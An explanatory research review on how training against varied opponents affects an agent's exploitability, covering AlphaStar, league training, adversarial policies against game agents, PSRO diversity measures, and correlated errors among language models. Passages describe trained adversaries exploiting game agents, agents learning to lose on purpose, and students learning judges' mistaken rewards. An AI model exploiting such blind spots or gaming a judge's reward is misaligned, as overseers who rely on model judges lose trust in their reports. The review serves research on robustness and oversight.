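AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service. Its final version won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to measure playing strength. They state that the games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

AlphaStar's opponents had little chance to study it. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players identified AlphaStar's accounts after 50 games, and DeepMind then began switching accounts to keep it hidden. This kept the rating fair but also prevented players from returning to a weakness they had found. KataGo's attackers, by contrast, could play a frozen copy of it about a million times.

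In December 2018, preliminary versions of AlphaStar won all ten of their games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. In an exhibition game the next month, MaNa beat a new prototype. His win is weak evidence of a blind spot, because too much had changed since the earlier games. The earlier agents could see all visible units on the map at once, whereas the prototype had to move a camera as people do. The prototype had trained for only seven days, and MaNa had already played five games against related agents. DeepMind rated the prototype almost as strong as an agent without the camera, but based that rating on its own internal leaderboard.

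Dave Churchill, who studies AI for StarCraft at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that the final AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen and that StarCraft was "nowhere near being 'solved'". The article gives no test of this, but other researchers later found examples in the recorded games that DeepMind released. In one, a human player hid a worker where AlphaStar could not see it. AlphaStar did not respond to the missing worker and lost to an early attack with workers and defensive buildings. In others, highly ranked players easily beat it with a cannon rush.

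The final AlphaStar's loss to a cannon rush looks like a result of training against opponents that had stopped using the strategy. DeepMind reports that such rushes were popular early in the league that produced the December 2018 agents, and that the agents abandoned them as training progressed. But the final AlphaStar came from a new league, where this may not have happened. It may also have lost for another reason, such as poor scouting.

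### A copy of the league that stayed narrow

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020, *TStarBot-X*) tried to reproduce AlphaStar at the Chinese company Tencent with much less computing power. They trained only Zerg agents, on one map, in a league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, all the agents were relying mainly on the same five types of unit, and the other Zerg units had gradually disappeared. An earlier 20-day run with a different network ended in much the same way.

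A league can collapse even with exploiters in it. Tencent's did, partly because it lacked computing power. AlphaStar processed training data about 50 times as fast, though it also had three races and four maps to learn. At Tencent's speed, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to train for as many steps between resets as AlphaStar's did. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to challenge a main agent that trained continuously, and they fell further behind over time.

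But computing power may not be the whole explanation. Han and colleagues also checked AlphaStar's recorded games against people. Its Zerg agent used only four kinds of unit in all its matches against other Zerg players, and all four were among the five that dominated Tencent's league. The agent used a few more kinds against Terran and Protoss, so training with all three races may have helped to preserve variety.

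The two systems never played each other, but they were trained by a similar method, which could explain why they play alike. The human data could also explain it, because both systems began by imitating human games, partly from the same versions of StarCraft. Han and colleagues raise the possibility that good play between two Zerg players doesn't require more units, in which case the narrowness is harmless.

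To make their league more varied, Han and colleagues trained six versions of the imitation agent on human games that featured particular units or strategies. Some exploiters started from these specialists. Others continued from past exploiters that could still beat the main agent, or came close, so they had less catching up to do. With the same computing power, the new league used many more kinds of unit than the copy of AlphaStar's league.

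League training produced a main agent that adapted to its opponents. For example, it built anti-air units against flying opponents, and units that can detect hidden enemies against ones that burrow. It also won nine of ten games against two human players at master level, the second-highest rank. But the three exploiters used to show this adaptation came from its own league, and the researchers did not train a new attacker to test whether the extra variety had made the agent harder to exploit.

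Training against strong exploiters also had a side effect. For a time, whenever an opponent walled off its base, the main agent built anti-air defences before it had seen any flying units. A strong exploiter in the league was building a wall and then attacking quickly by air, and the main agent had learned to react to the wall. The defences would be wasted against an opponent who built a wall for another reason.

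### Exploiters with assigned goals

In AlphaStar's league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters were getting worse at finding the remaining weaknesses.

Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, saw a similar decline in their copy of AlphaStar, which played only Protoss against Protoss. They suspected that an exploiter searching through all possible strategies becomes less and less likely to find one that beats a strong agent. In their program, ROA-Star, they therefore gave most exploiters a strategy from human games, which each exploiter kept until its next reset.

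Some exploiters received strategies that the main agent won with most often. They started from a copy of the main agent and looked for weaknesses in how it controlled its units. Other exploiters received strategies that the main agent played worst, a sign that it had hardly explored them. These started from the imitation agent and looked for gaps in the main agent's choice of strategy.

ROA-Star also learned to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and it received a reward when its scouting improved the prediction. Huang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, with five days of training each. They then measured each main agent's lowest win rate against any other main agent.

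| Version | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With randomly chosen strategies for the exploiters | 12% |
| With prediction and scouting | 19% |
| With assigned strategies for the exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with assigned strategies, prediction and scouting | 50% |

Choosing the exploiters' strategies deliberately worked better than choosing them at random. Better scouting helped almost as much as better exploiters, and the two together helped far more than either alone. Some of AlphaStar's losses to unusual strategies may therefore have come from failing to notice in time what the opponent was doing, which can make an agent lose even to strategies it has practised against.

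After ten days of training, the copy of AlphaStar won an average of 70.2% of games against all the agents in both leagues, but only 1% against the opponent it did worst against. ROA-Star averaged 84.1%, with a minimum of 44%. The opponent that beat the copy almost every time may simply have been a stronger player, since ROA-Star's main agent had a higher Elo throughout. The copy also used far less computing power than the original AlphaStar, whose exploiters may have stayed effective for longer.

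Huang and colleagues tested repeated play by having three professionals each play 20 games against ROA-Star, which had trained for 50 days. The players were encouraged to try different methods and look for weaknesses. ROA-Star beat one of them 12–8 and drew 10–10 with the other two. It led all three at first, but its win rate dropped as they learned more about it. Against the two who drew, it must have lost more of the later games than it won.

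Huang and colleagues conclude that none of the players found a strategy that could beat ROA-Star consistently. ROA-Star did better than KataGo did against people who knew the cyclic attack, but those people had learned the attack from a trained adversary. Twenty games is little time to discover such a plan, and given the downward trend, ROA-Star might not have held out for longer.

### Adversarial policies in StarCraft

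Researchers have trained adversarial policies against StarCraft agents, but those agents were much weaker than AlphaStar. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) attacked an agent that had a small network. That agent beat the game's built-in bots, up to the "Elite" level, in more than 94% of games. AlphaStar's imitation agent already did about as well against the Elite bot before any league training, and DeepMind puts that bot at around gold level, the third-lowest of seven human ranks.

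Guo and colleagues trained their adversary to increase the gap between its own expected reward and the victim's. It won 98% of games, compared with 31% for an adversary trained with the method that Gleave and colleagues had used on simulated robots. The older method rewards the adversary only for its own results. In this version of StarCraft, agents also earned rewards during the game, such as for gathering resources, so an adversary could earn rewards without harming the victim.

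They then retrained the victim against each adversary and measured how often it avoided losing.

| Victim's extra training | Against the older method's adversary | Against the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Against the older method's adversary | 87% | 4% |
| Against the new adversary | 99% | 89% |

Practice against the stronger adversary protected the victim from both adversaries, but practising against the weaker one gave it almost no protection from the stronger. So the quality of a league's exploiters matters as well as their number. But the retrained victim was not tested against a newly trained adversary, which is the test that KataGo's defences failed. Before retraining, the victim also had a lot left to learn about normal play, since its win rate against an ordinary agent rose from 46% to 83% after it practised against the new adversary and ordinary opponents.

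*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared agents trained by self-play with agents from a method that aims for equilibrium. This method keeps more than one agent for each side and trains them against the strongest opponents it has for the other side. In StarCraft, the method's agents won about 75% of games against self-play agents. New adversaries trained against a self-play agent beat it more often than its original training opponent had, but new adversaries did worse than the original opponent against the method's agents. This supports the idea that choosing strong opponents makes an agent harder to exploit, but the agents were again small and the comparison included no exploiters like AlphaStar's.

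None of these adversaries faced an agent from a full league, so StarCraft has no equivalent of the attack on KataGo. Han and colleagues released TStarBot-X's code and trained network, so an attacker could train against a frozen copy of it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Go has no strong program trained in a league.

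## When does variety among opponents make an agent harder to exploit?

Deliberately choosing exploiters' strategies helped ROA-Star, and each new training opponent needs its own training run. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that pick the most useful opponent to add next, but they disagree about whether it should be the one that differs most from the existing opponents.

### Adding one best response at a time

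Much of this work builds on policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, a procedure that Lanctot and colleagues introduced. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. An oracle is any method that finds a good response to given opponents, usually reinforcement learning. PSRO repeats four steps:

1. Play all the agents in the population against each other and put the average results in a table.
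2. Find an equilibrium of the table, as if picking an agent were a single move in a game.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn at random from that equilibrium.
4. Add the new agent to the population.

Suppose the population starts with rock alone. The table has one entry, a draw, so the equilibrium is to always play rock, and the best response is paper. With paper added, the equilibrium is to always play paper, which beats rock, and the best response is scissors. Once all three are in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No response gains anything against this mix, so the procedure stops.

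| Population | Equilibrium of the table | Its exploitability | Lowest exploitability of any mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, call population exploitability:

population exploitability = the lowest exploitability that any mix of the population's agents can reach.

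The safest mix of only rock and paper is one third rock and two thirds paper. Against this mix, scissors gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and paper also gains 1/3. The table's equilibrium is much less safe because the table has no column for scissors.

Self-play and fictitious play follow the same steps as PSRO, but instead of the equilibrium, self-play uses only the latest agent and fictitious play uses an equal mix of all earlier agents. With exact best responses, PSRO always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it does here. Adding every strategy is impossible in a large game, so the order in which PSRO adds them matters.

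### Measuring variety

Two agents can differ in what they do or in which opponents they beat. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) calls these behavioural diversity and response diversity. The two best-known diversity measures both measure response diversity.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proposed effective diversity. It is

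sum over all pairs of agents i and j of p(i) · p(j) · max(r(i, j), 0),

where r(i, j) is i's average result against j, and p(i) is i's share of the table's equilibrium. The measure ignores agents that are too weak to appear in the equilibrium, so an agent can't raise the score by losing in a new way. In rock-paper-scissors there are three winning pairs, and each adds 1/3 · 1/3 · 1, for a total of 1/3. If one agent beats all the others, it makes up the whole equilibrium and the score is zero.

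To increase effective diversity, Balduzzi and colleagues changed the third step of PSRO so that each agent in the equilibrium trains only against opponents it already beats or draws with. They argue that fixing weaknesses makes agents more alike, since a rock player that learns to cope with paper becomes more like scissors. They tested the method on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area. With the same number of training runs, the method's populations beat those of ordinary PSRO and self-play.

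Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, count every agent, including the weak ones, because a weak agent may lead to a strong one later. They compare agents by their rows in the table of results, M. The matrix L = M·Mᵀ has a large entry for two agents that win and lose against the same opponents. Their measure is

diversity = trace(I − (L + I)⁻¹) = sum of λ ÷ (1 + λ) over the eigenvalues λ of L,

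where I is the identity matrix. This is the average size of a random sample of agents, drawn in a way that avoids similar ones. The chance of drawing a particular set is proportional to the determinant of its part of L, which is zero if two of its agents have identical rows. A new agent is then trained to maximise its payoff plus a bonus for the diversity it adds.

Applied to small populations, the two measures give different answers.

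| Population | Effective diversity | Determinant-based diversity | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rock, rock, paper | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0 |

Adding paper to a population that has only rock makes it much harder to exploit, but effective diversity stays at zero. Adding a second copy of rock raises the determinant-based score, even though it adds no new strategy.

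Perez Nieves and colleagues tested their method on tables of results from 28 games, including one for 888 AlphaStar agents. In the AlphaStar test, each method they compared built up a population from mixes of those agents. Theirs came close to zero exploitability with fewer than 50 agents, while the other methods stopped improving earlier. But the only possible attackers were mixes of the same 888 agents, so the test would not have revealed a blind spot that all 888 shared.

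### Why a more varied population can be easier to exploit

Perez Nieves and colleagues describe a game in which pursuing effective diversity backfires. The game adds a fourth strategy, X, to rock-paper-scissors. X earns 0.4 against each of the other three, so a player who always plays X can't be exploited, and any population without X can lose 0.4 per game.

The method of Balduzzi and colleagues never finds X if it starts from rock, paper or scissors. Once the population contains all three, the method trains rock only against rock and scissors. Another rock player averages 0.5 against those two, while X averages only 0.4, so training produces more rock. The same happens with paper and scissors. Ordinary PSRO trains against all three together and finds X immediately. When X joins the population, exploitability falls from 0.4 to 0, but effective diversity also falls, from 0.33 to 0.

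Yao and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including both of these, try to enlarge what Balduzzi and colleagues call the gamescape, the range of results that mixes of the population can achieve against the known opponents. They prove that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lower population exploitability.

A population with more varied results can be easier to exploit, as a modified game of rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose players may also resign, which loses to every other move, and the only known opponent plays rock. A population of rock and paper gets results from 0 to 1 against this opponent. A population of paper and resigning gets results from −1 to 1, so its gamescape is larger. But scissors beats both of its strategies, so its exploitability is 1, compared with 0.33 for rock and paper. Yao and colleagues warn that agents may learn to lose on purpose in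 this way to produce more varied results.

Now suppose that, instead of resigning, players may use a shield that draws against everything. Adding the shield to rock and paper doesn't enlarge the gamescape, because the shield and rock both draw against the known opponent, rock. But it reduces the population's exploitability to zero, though you couldn't tell this from results against rock alone.

As a remedy, Yao and colleagues measure differences in behaviour rather than in results. Their new agent maximises

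payoff against the opponents' equilibrium + λ · distance to the nearest mix of existing agents,

where λ sets the size of the bonus. The distance depends on how often an agent's own choices would lead to each situation and action, so it doesn't depend on which opponents are already known. The bonus rewards agents that no mix of the existing ones can reproduce. Widening the set of possible mixes never makes a population more exploitable, and once the set contains an equilibrium, population exploitability is zero.

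This guarantee is weak, however, because a wider set of mixes may be just as exploitable as before. Resigning would also earn the bonus, since it is unlike any mix of rock and paper, and only the payoff term would count against it.

### Choosing the addition that removes the most weakness

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, choose which strategies to add by population exploitability itself rather than by a measure of variety. They first prove that for every rule that uses only the table of results, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all of them. In some of these games, a rule with access to the full game would need only a few additions. For example, with 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses just one, it would need at most three additions, compared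 with 99 for a rule that uses only the table.

Global PSRO relies on estimates because no practical method has access to the full game. In each round, it trains several candidates against different mixes of the current population. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be with each candidate added, by training a new opponent against the expanded population while that population adjusts its own mix. The candidate with the lowest estimated exploitability joins the population, along with the opponent trained to test it.

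Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on several card and dice games, giving each method the same amount of play. The largest game was 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid their cards for a series of prizes. The table shows estimated population exploitability at the end of training, averaged over four runs. The middle column is for ordinary PSRO, and the last is for PSRO with the behavioural bonus of Yao and colleagues.

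| Opponents for the new agent | No bonus | With bonus for different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the table | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| All agents equally often | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| AlphaRank, a ranking method | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics, which keeps every agent in use | 0.366 | 0.309 |

Global PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.046. The bonus for different behaviour helped with three of the four ways of choosing opponents, but the best result with the bonus was still more than three times as high as Global PSRO's.

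In a further experiment on smaller games, Zhang and colleagues generated the same varied candidates but picked one at random, and the method lost much of its advantage. The variety therefore helped mainly by giving the selection step different candidates to choose from. Adding a behavioural bonus when generating candidates clearly helped in Leduc poker, a game with six cards, but helped less consistently elsewhere. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, ordinary PSRO did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better, because its table soon covers most of the game.

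The method's estimates depend on the opponents it trains. If those opponents miss a weakness, the population looks safer than it is. This matters little in small card games, where researchers can check the estimates exactly, but it would matter a lot in Go.

### Does variety matter less near the top?

A large population may be unnecessary if strong players rarely form cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the games people enjoy have this property. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of similar skill. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest at fairly low to middling skill, where many styles beat one another, and narrows again towards perfect play.

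"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can contain enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player can signal n bits through their moves before the game is decided. Strategies can then use their opening moves to identify themselves and let a prearranged table determine who wins. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle of 2ⁿ strategies. In Go, players can signal at least 1,000 bits, so there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But these strategies often lose deliberately, so the proof doesn't show that agents trained to win will get caught in such cycles.

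In a simplified version of the model, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles exist only within a layer. Czarnecki and colleagues consider training that repeatedly replaces a member of a fixed-size population with a new agent that beats all the current members. This training converges if the population has at least as many members as there are strategies in the lowest layer that any member occupies. Training would therefore need the most opponents at middling skill and fewer near the top.

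Records of human games fit this shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds it in games from two online servers. The groups of players who beat one another in cycles never had many more than 50 members, so the paper concludes that a population of 50 gives good coverage. *JiangJun* (2023) analyses more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and finds the most cycles among players with average win rates between 40% and 60%.

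Part of the xiangqi pattern follows from how cycles are counted, though. Each player in a three-player cycle beats one of the other two and loses to the other. A player who beats 50 of 100 opponents and loses to the rest has 2,500 such pairs of opponents, while one who beats 90 and loses to 10 has 900. Players with high win rates would therefore tend to appear in fewer cycles even if the game had no special shape.

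The cyclic attack on KataGo is a problem for the simple version of the model. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats beginners, and beginners beat the attacker. Strategies in a cycle must share a layer, so KataGo would be in the same layer as beginners and every player who beats beginners but loses to KataGo. A population as large as that layer is infeasible.

The broader claim could still be true. A perfect Go player never loses, so cycles must disappear at the top, but KataGo may be far below that level. Records of human games also contain only strategies that people thought worth playing, so they would not include the attacker's. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training algorithms may find weak strategies that happen to beat their current opponents, so cycles can cause more trouble for algorithms than for people. The spinning top plausibly explains how much variety an agent needs to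 play well against normal opponents, but it is a poor guide to how much the agent needs against an attacker who doesn't care about playing well.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners and opponents

Training with a population of agents helps an agent deal with others it hasn't trained with. Lanctot and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs in laser tag, a game where two agents score by hitting each other with light beams. They also measured how much reward agents lost in such pairings on larger maps and when trained with a faster version of PSRO, which trains ten levels of agents at once, each against a mix of the levels below.

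| Map | Reward lost, ordinary co-training | Reward lost, population training |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Largest | 71.7% | 15.0% |

The first few levels provided most of the benefit. On the largest map, three levels reduced the loss to 24.6% and five levels reduced it to 15.6%, and the last five levels added almost nothing. On two of the three maps, population-trained agents earned about 7% less with their own training partners than ordinary agents did with theirs. In an apple-collecting game where agents hardly need to coordinate, ordinary agents lost only 0.3% with unfamiliar counterparts, so population training had almost no loss to reduce.

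In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to play Overcooked, a purely cooperative game, with many self-play partners and earlier, weaker versions of those partners. It worked better with unfamiliar partners, including people, than agents trained by self-play did. In the experiment by Teiletche and colleagues, adding earlier versions didn't help with partners who only plate and serve. The results probably differ because the test partners did. Practice with slower, clumsier versions prepares an agent to work with people of varying skill, but it doesn't teach the agent to load onions if every version of every partner already does that job.

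In competitive games, the evidence mostly concerns fixed opponents. In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) used a computer-security game in which an attacker and a defender secretly take control of a resource from each other. Each takeover reduces the score of the player who makes it, and neither side automatically learns when the other has moved. They trained one defender with a version of PSRO called Flip-PSRO, and another by iterated best response, in which each new agent trains only against the latest opponent.

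| Defender | Average reward, training opponents | Average reward, unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-PSRO | 31 | 32 |
| Iterated best response | 23 | 14 |

The advantage was much larger against unseen opponents, where variety should matter most. But these opponents followed hand-written rules, such as attacking at regular intervals, and none had been trained to beat the defender.

Varied opponents are also more useful to an agent that can tell them apart. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent for two small poker games against a league, past versions of itself, and hand-written players with typical human flaws. The agent could look back at earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand from the flawed players, versus 0.5 for an agent trained only in a league. It did similarly well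 against flawed players it had never met and stayed close to equilibrium play. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the trained agent, it won only about half as much.

Training against varied opponents makes an agent better at exploiting others, but not necessarily harder to exploit. Lanctot and colleagues found that the two goals conflicted in Leduc poker. Their population-trained agents won more from fixed opponents than agents trained by a neural version of fictitious play, but were easier to exploit.

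Testing whether variety makes an agent harder to exploit requires new attackers. In 2022 Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave tested population training this way in two simple simulated games. New adversaries could still beat victims that had trained against a population, but they needed more training to do it, and victims from larger populations tended to take longer to beat. Ding also trained agents for two-player fighting games, a much more complex setting, and they remained exploitable.

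### Different behaviour or different weaknesses?

Zhang and colleagues provide the best support for selecting opponents by the weaknesses they expose. Their method beat the behavioural bonus with the same amount of play. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*. They evolved both sides of three games, including Pong and a chase between a cat and a mouse. In each generation, one side's best strategies became the opponents for the other side.

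The original version of their method chose opponents that behaved differently. One of the new versions holds a tournament between the candidates and the previous opponents, then ranks the previous opponents by how well they did against each candidate. It keeps candidates that produce different rankings, because two candidates that beat the same opponents pose the same challenge, even if they behave differently. Selecting by tournament results gave stronger and more varied strategies than selecting by behaviour. However, Anne and colleagues also used tournaments to measure the outcome, which may have favoured this kind of selection. They did not measure exploitability.

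An agent also needs to practise in varied situations, not just against varied opponents. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) trained agents for laser tag and car racing on pairs of opponents and maps. For each pair, the method estimated the agent's regret, the gap between its result and the best possible one. The opponent with the highest average regret and the map with the highest average regret did not always form the hardest pair. A population can therefore contain the right opponent and still fail to expose a weakness if the agent never meets that opponent in the right situation. KataGo's developers dealt with this by starting some games from positions with threatened loops.

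Samvelyan used a similar idea to test TiZero, a strong agent for simulated football. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas and looked in each for a situation where another agent would do much better than TiZero. Covering the whole pitch kept the search from returning the same failure repeatedly, and the comparison with other agents ensured that each situation showed a real mistake. The search found a wide range of weaknesses, including errors involving the offside rule.

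Different behaviour is therefore mainly useful for finding candidates, and the weakness a candidate exposes is a better reason to keep it. But measuring that weakness in a game like Go takes a lot of compute. If each test used as much as the larger cyclic attack on KataGo, comparing ten possible additions to a population would take 2,930 V100-days. A test that used less compute might miss loops altogether and rate every candidate as equally useless, leaving the developer to choose by differences in behaviour alone.

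## Do language models trained on each other's outputs fail in the same places?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of selected material. Other models often write some of that material, so they influence what the new model practises, much as opponents influence what a Go program practises.

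### How one model shapes another

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student may train on text the teacher has written, or on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens the teacher was likely to produce.

Developers also use models to write synthetic data, such as exercises and sample answers, and mix it with text written by people. A model trained on this mix imitates, to some degree, the model that wrote the synthetic data, even if nobody intended it to.

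A model can also act as a judge that scores other models' answers. When training uses these scores as a reward, the student model moves towards answers the judge scores highly, even if it is never trained on the judge's own writing. If the judge scores a certain kind of wrong answer as right, training rewards the student for giving that kind of answer.

Models may fail alike without any of these links, because nearly all of them learn from much the same web text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using models to write and test software, adds that vendors build on common base models and evaluate against the same test suites, and concludes that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence. Comparing finished models can only show that they resemble each other. To show that training on another model's outputs causes a shared failure, researchers have to change those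 outputs and keep the rest of the training the same.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

If two models both miss a four-option question and each picks a wrong option at random, they will agree one time in three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares this figure with how often models agreed when both were wrong, using the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards.

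| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected when both are wrong | Average agreement found | Pairs above the expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% | 97.5% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard 2 (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% | 100% |

The expected rate is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options.

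These expected rates assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. Suppose three quarters of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two such models, choosing independently, would agree 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time. Tempting wrong options could therefore explain almost all of the agreement on HELM. They may also explain much of the higher rate in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

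Using other models as the baseline can account for tempting wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares each pair's agreement with how often the remaining models agree when they miss the same question. This shows whether two models are unusually alike, but it also subtracts any mistake that all the models learned from the same web text.

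In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome pushes everyone's error in the same direction, but this should affect people too. However, the human range comes from earlier research that used different questions.

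### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, count all agreement, right or wrong, and then subtract what chance would produce. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If two independent models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, they agree with probability

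chance agreement = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1).

The measure, called CAPA, is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

Kim and colleagues' measure, CAPA, can rank the same models differently than the ratio of joint failures to expected joint failures does. In the invented examples below, every model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly.

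| Questions both models miss | Same wrong option when both miss | Ratio of joint failures to expected | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | One third of the time | 1 | 0 |
| 4% | Always | 1 | 0.08 |
| 10% | One third of the time | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 60% of the time | 2.5 | 0.31 |

The models in the second row always give the same answer when both are wrong, but they miss the same questions no more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues' measure would give them the highest possible score, although each could still catch most of the other's mistakes. For finding shared blind spots, how often models fail together matters more than whether their wrong answers match. CAPA reflects both, but it treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen.

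Measures that compare two models at a time can miss failures that a whole group shares. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen cases is a small number, and the excess did not appear in other subjects.

### Family, size and accuracy

Kim and colleagues estimated how much each shared feature adds to agreement when two models are both wrong. After they accounted for the other features, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points.

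More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on their mistakes more often, by about 13.5 percentage points on HELM and 5 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy mattered far more than a shared company on HELM, but slightly less on Hugging Face.

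Published information does not show every connection between models. A Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of HELM's questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. The appeal of particular wrong options can hardly explain such close agreement.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Comparing across developers rules out similarities that arise when a developer builds one model from another, but developers can also train on a competitor's outputs. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Models often write the examples for this kind of fine-tuning, so training on model outputs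 may partly explain the stronger trend, but Goel and colleagues did not test this and say the causes remain an open question.

Accurate models might also look alike because the few questions they still miss are especially hard. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason. Wrong answer keys could also make good models look alike, since they would all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test where 15 small models estimated quantities. It flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, but removing those questions hardly changed the shared error.

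Those 15 models also made similar errors whether or not they came from the same family. Across all pairs, the correlation between their average errors was about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. This conflicts with the family effect that Kim and colleagues found, perhaps because the test used only small models and a different kind of question. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a result closer to theirs, using programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by the same model failed together more often than programs by different models, but mixing models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

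### Similar answers to open questions

Models also give similar answers to open-ended requests, where no answer is wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 of these requests, including one for a metaphor about time. It used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

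*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Even answers with clearly different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that models share ideas.

A smaller effect remains. Between 20% and 32% of the answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of answers from the same model did, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may just reflect human writing. Nobody has collected a good set of human answers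 for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried, but suspected language models had written most of the answers they received.

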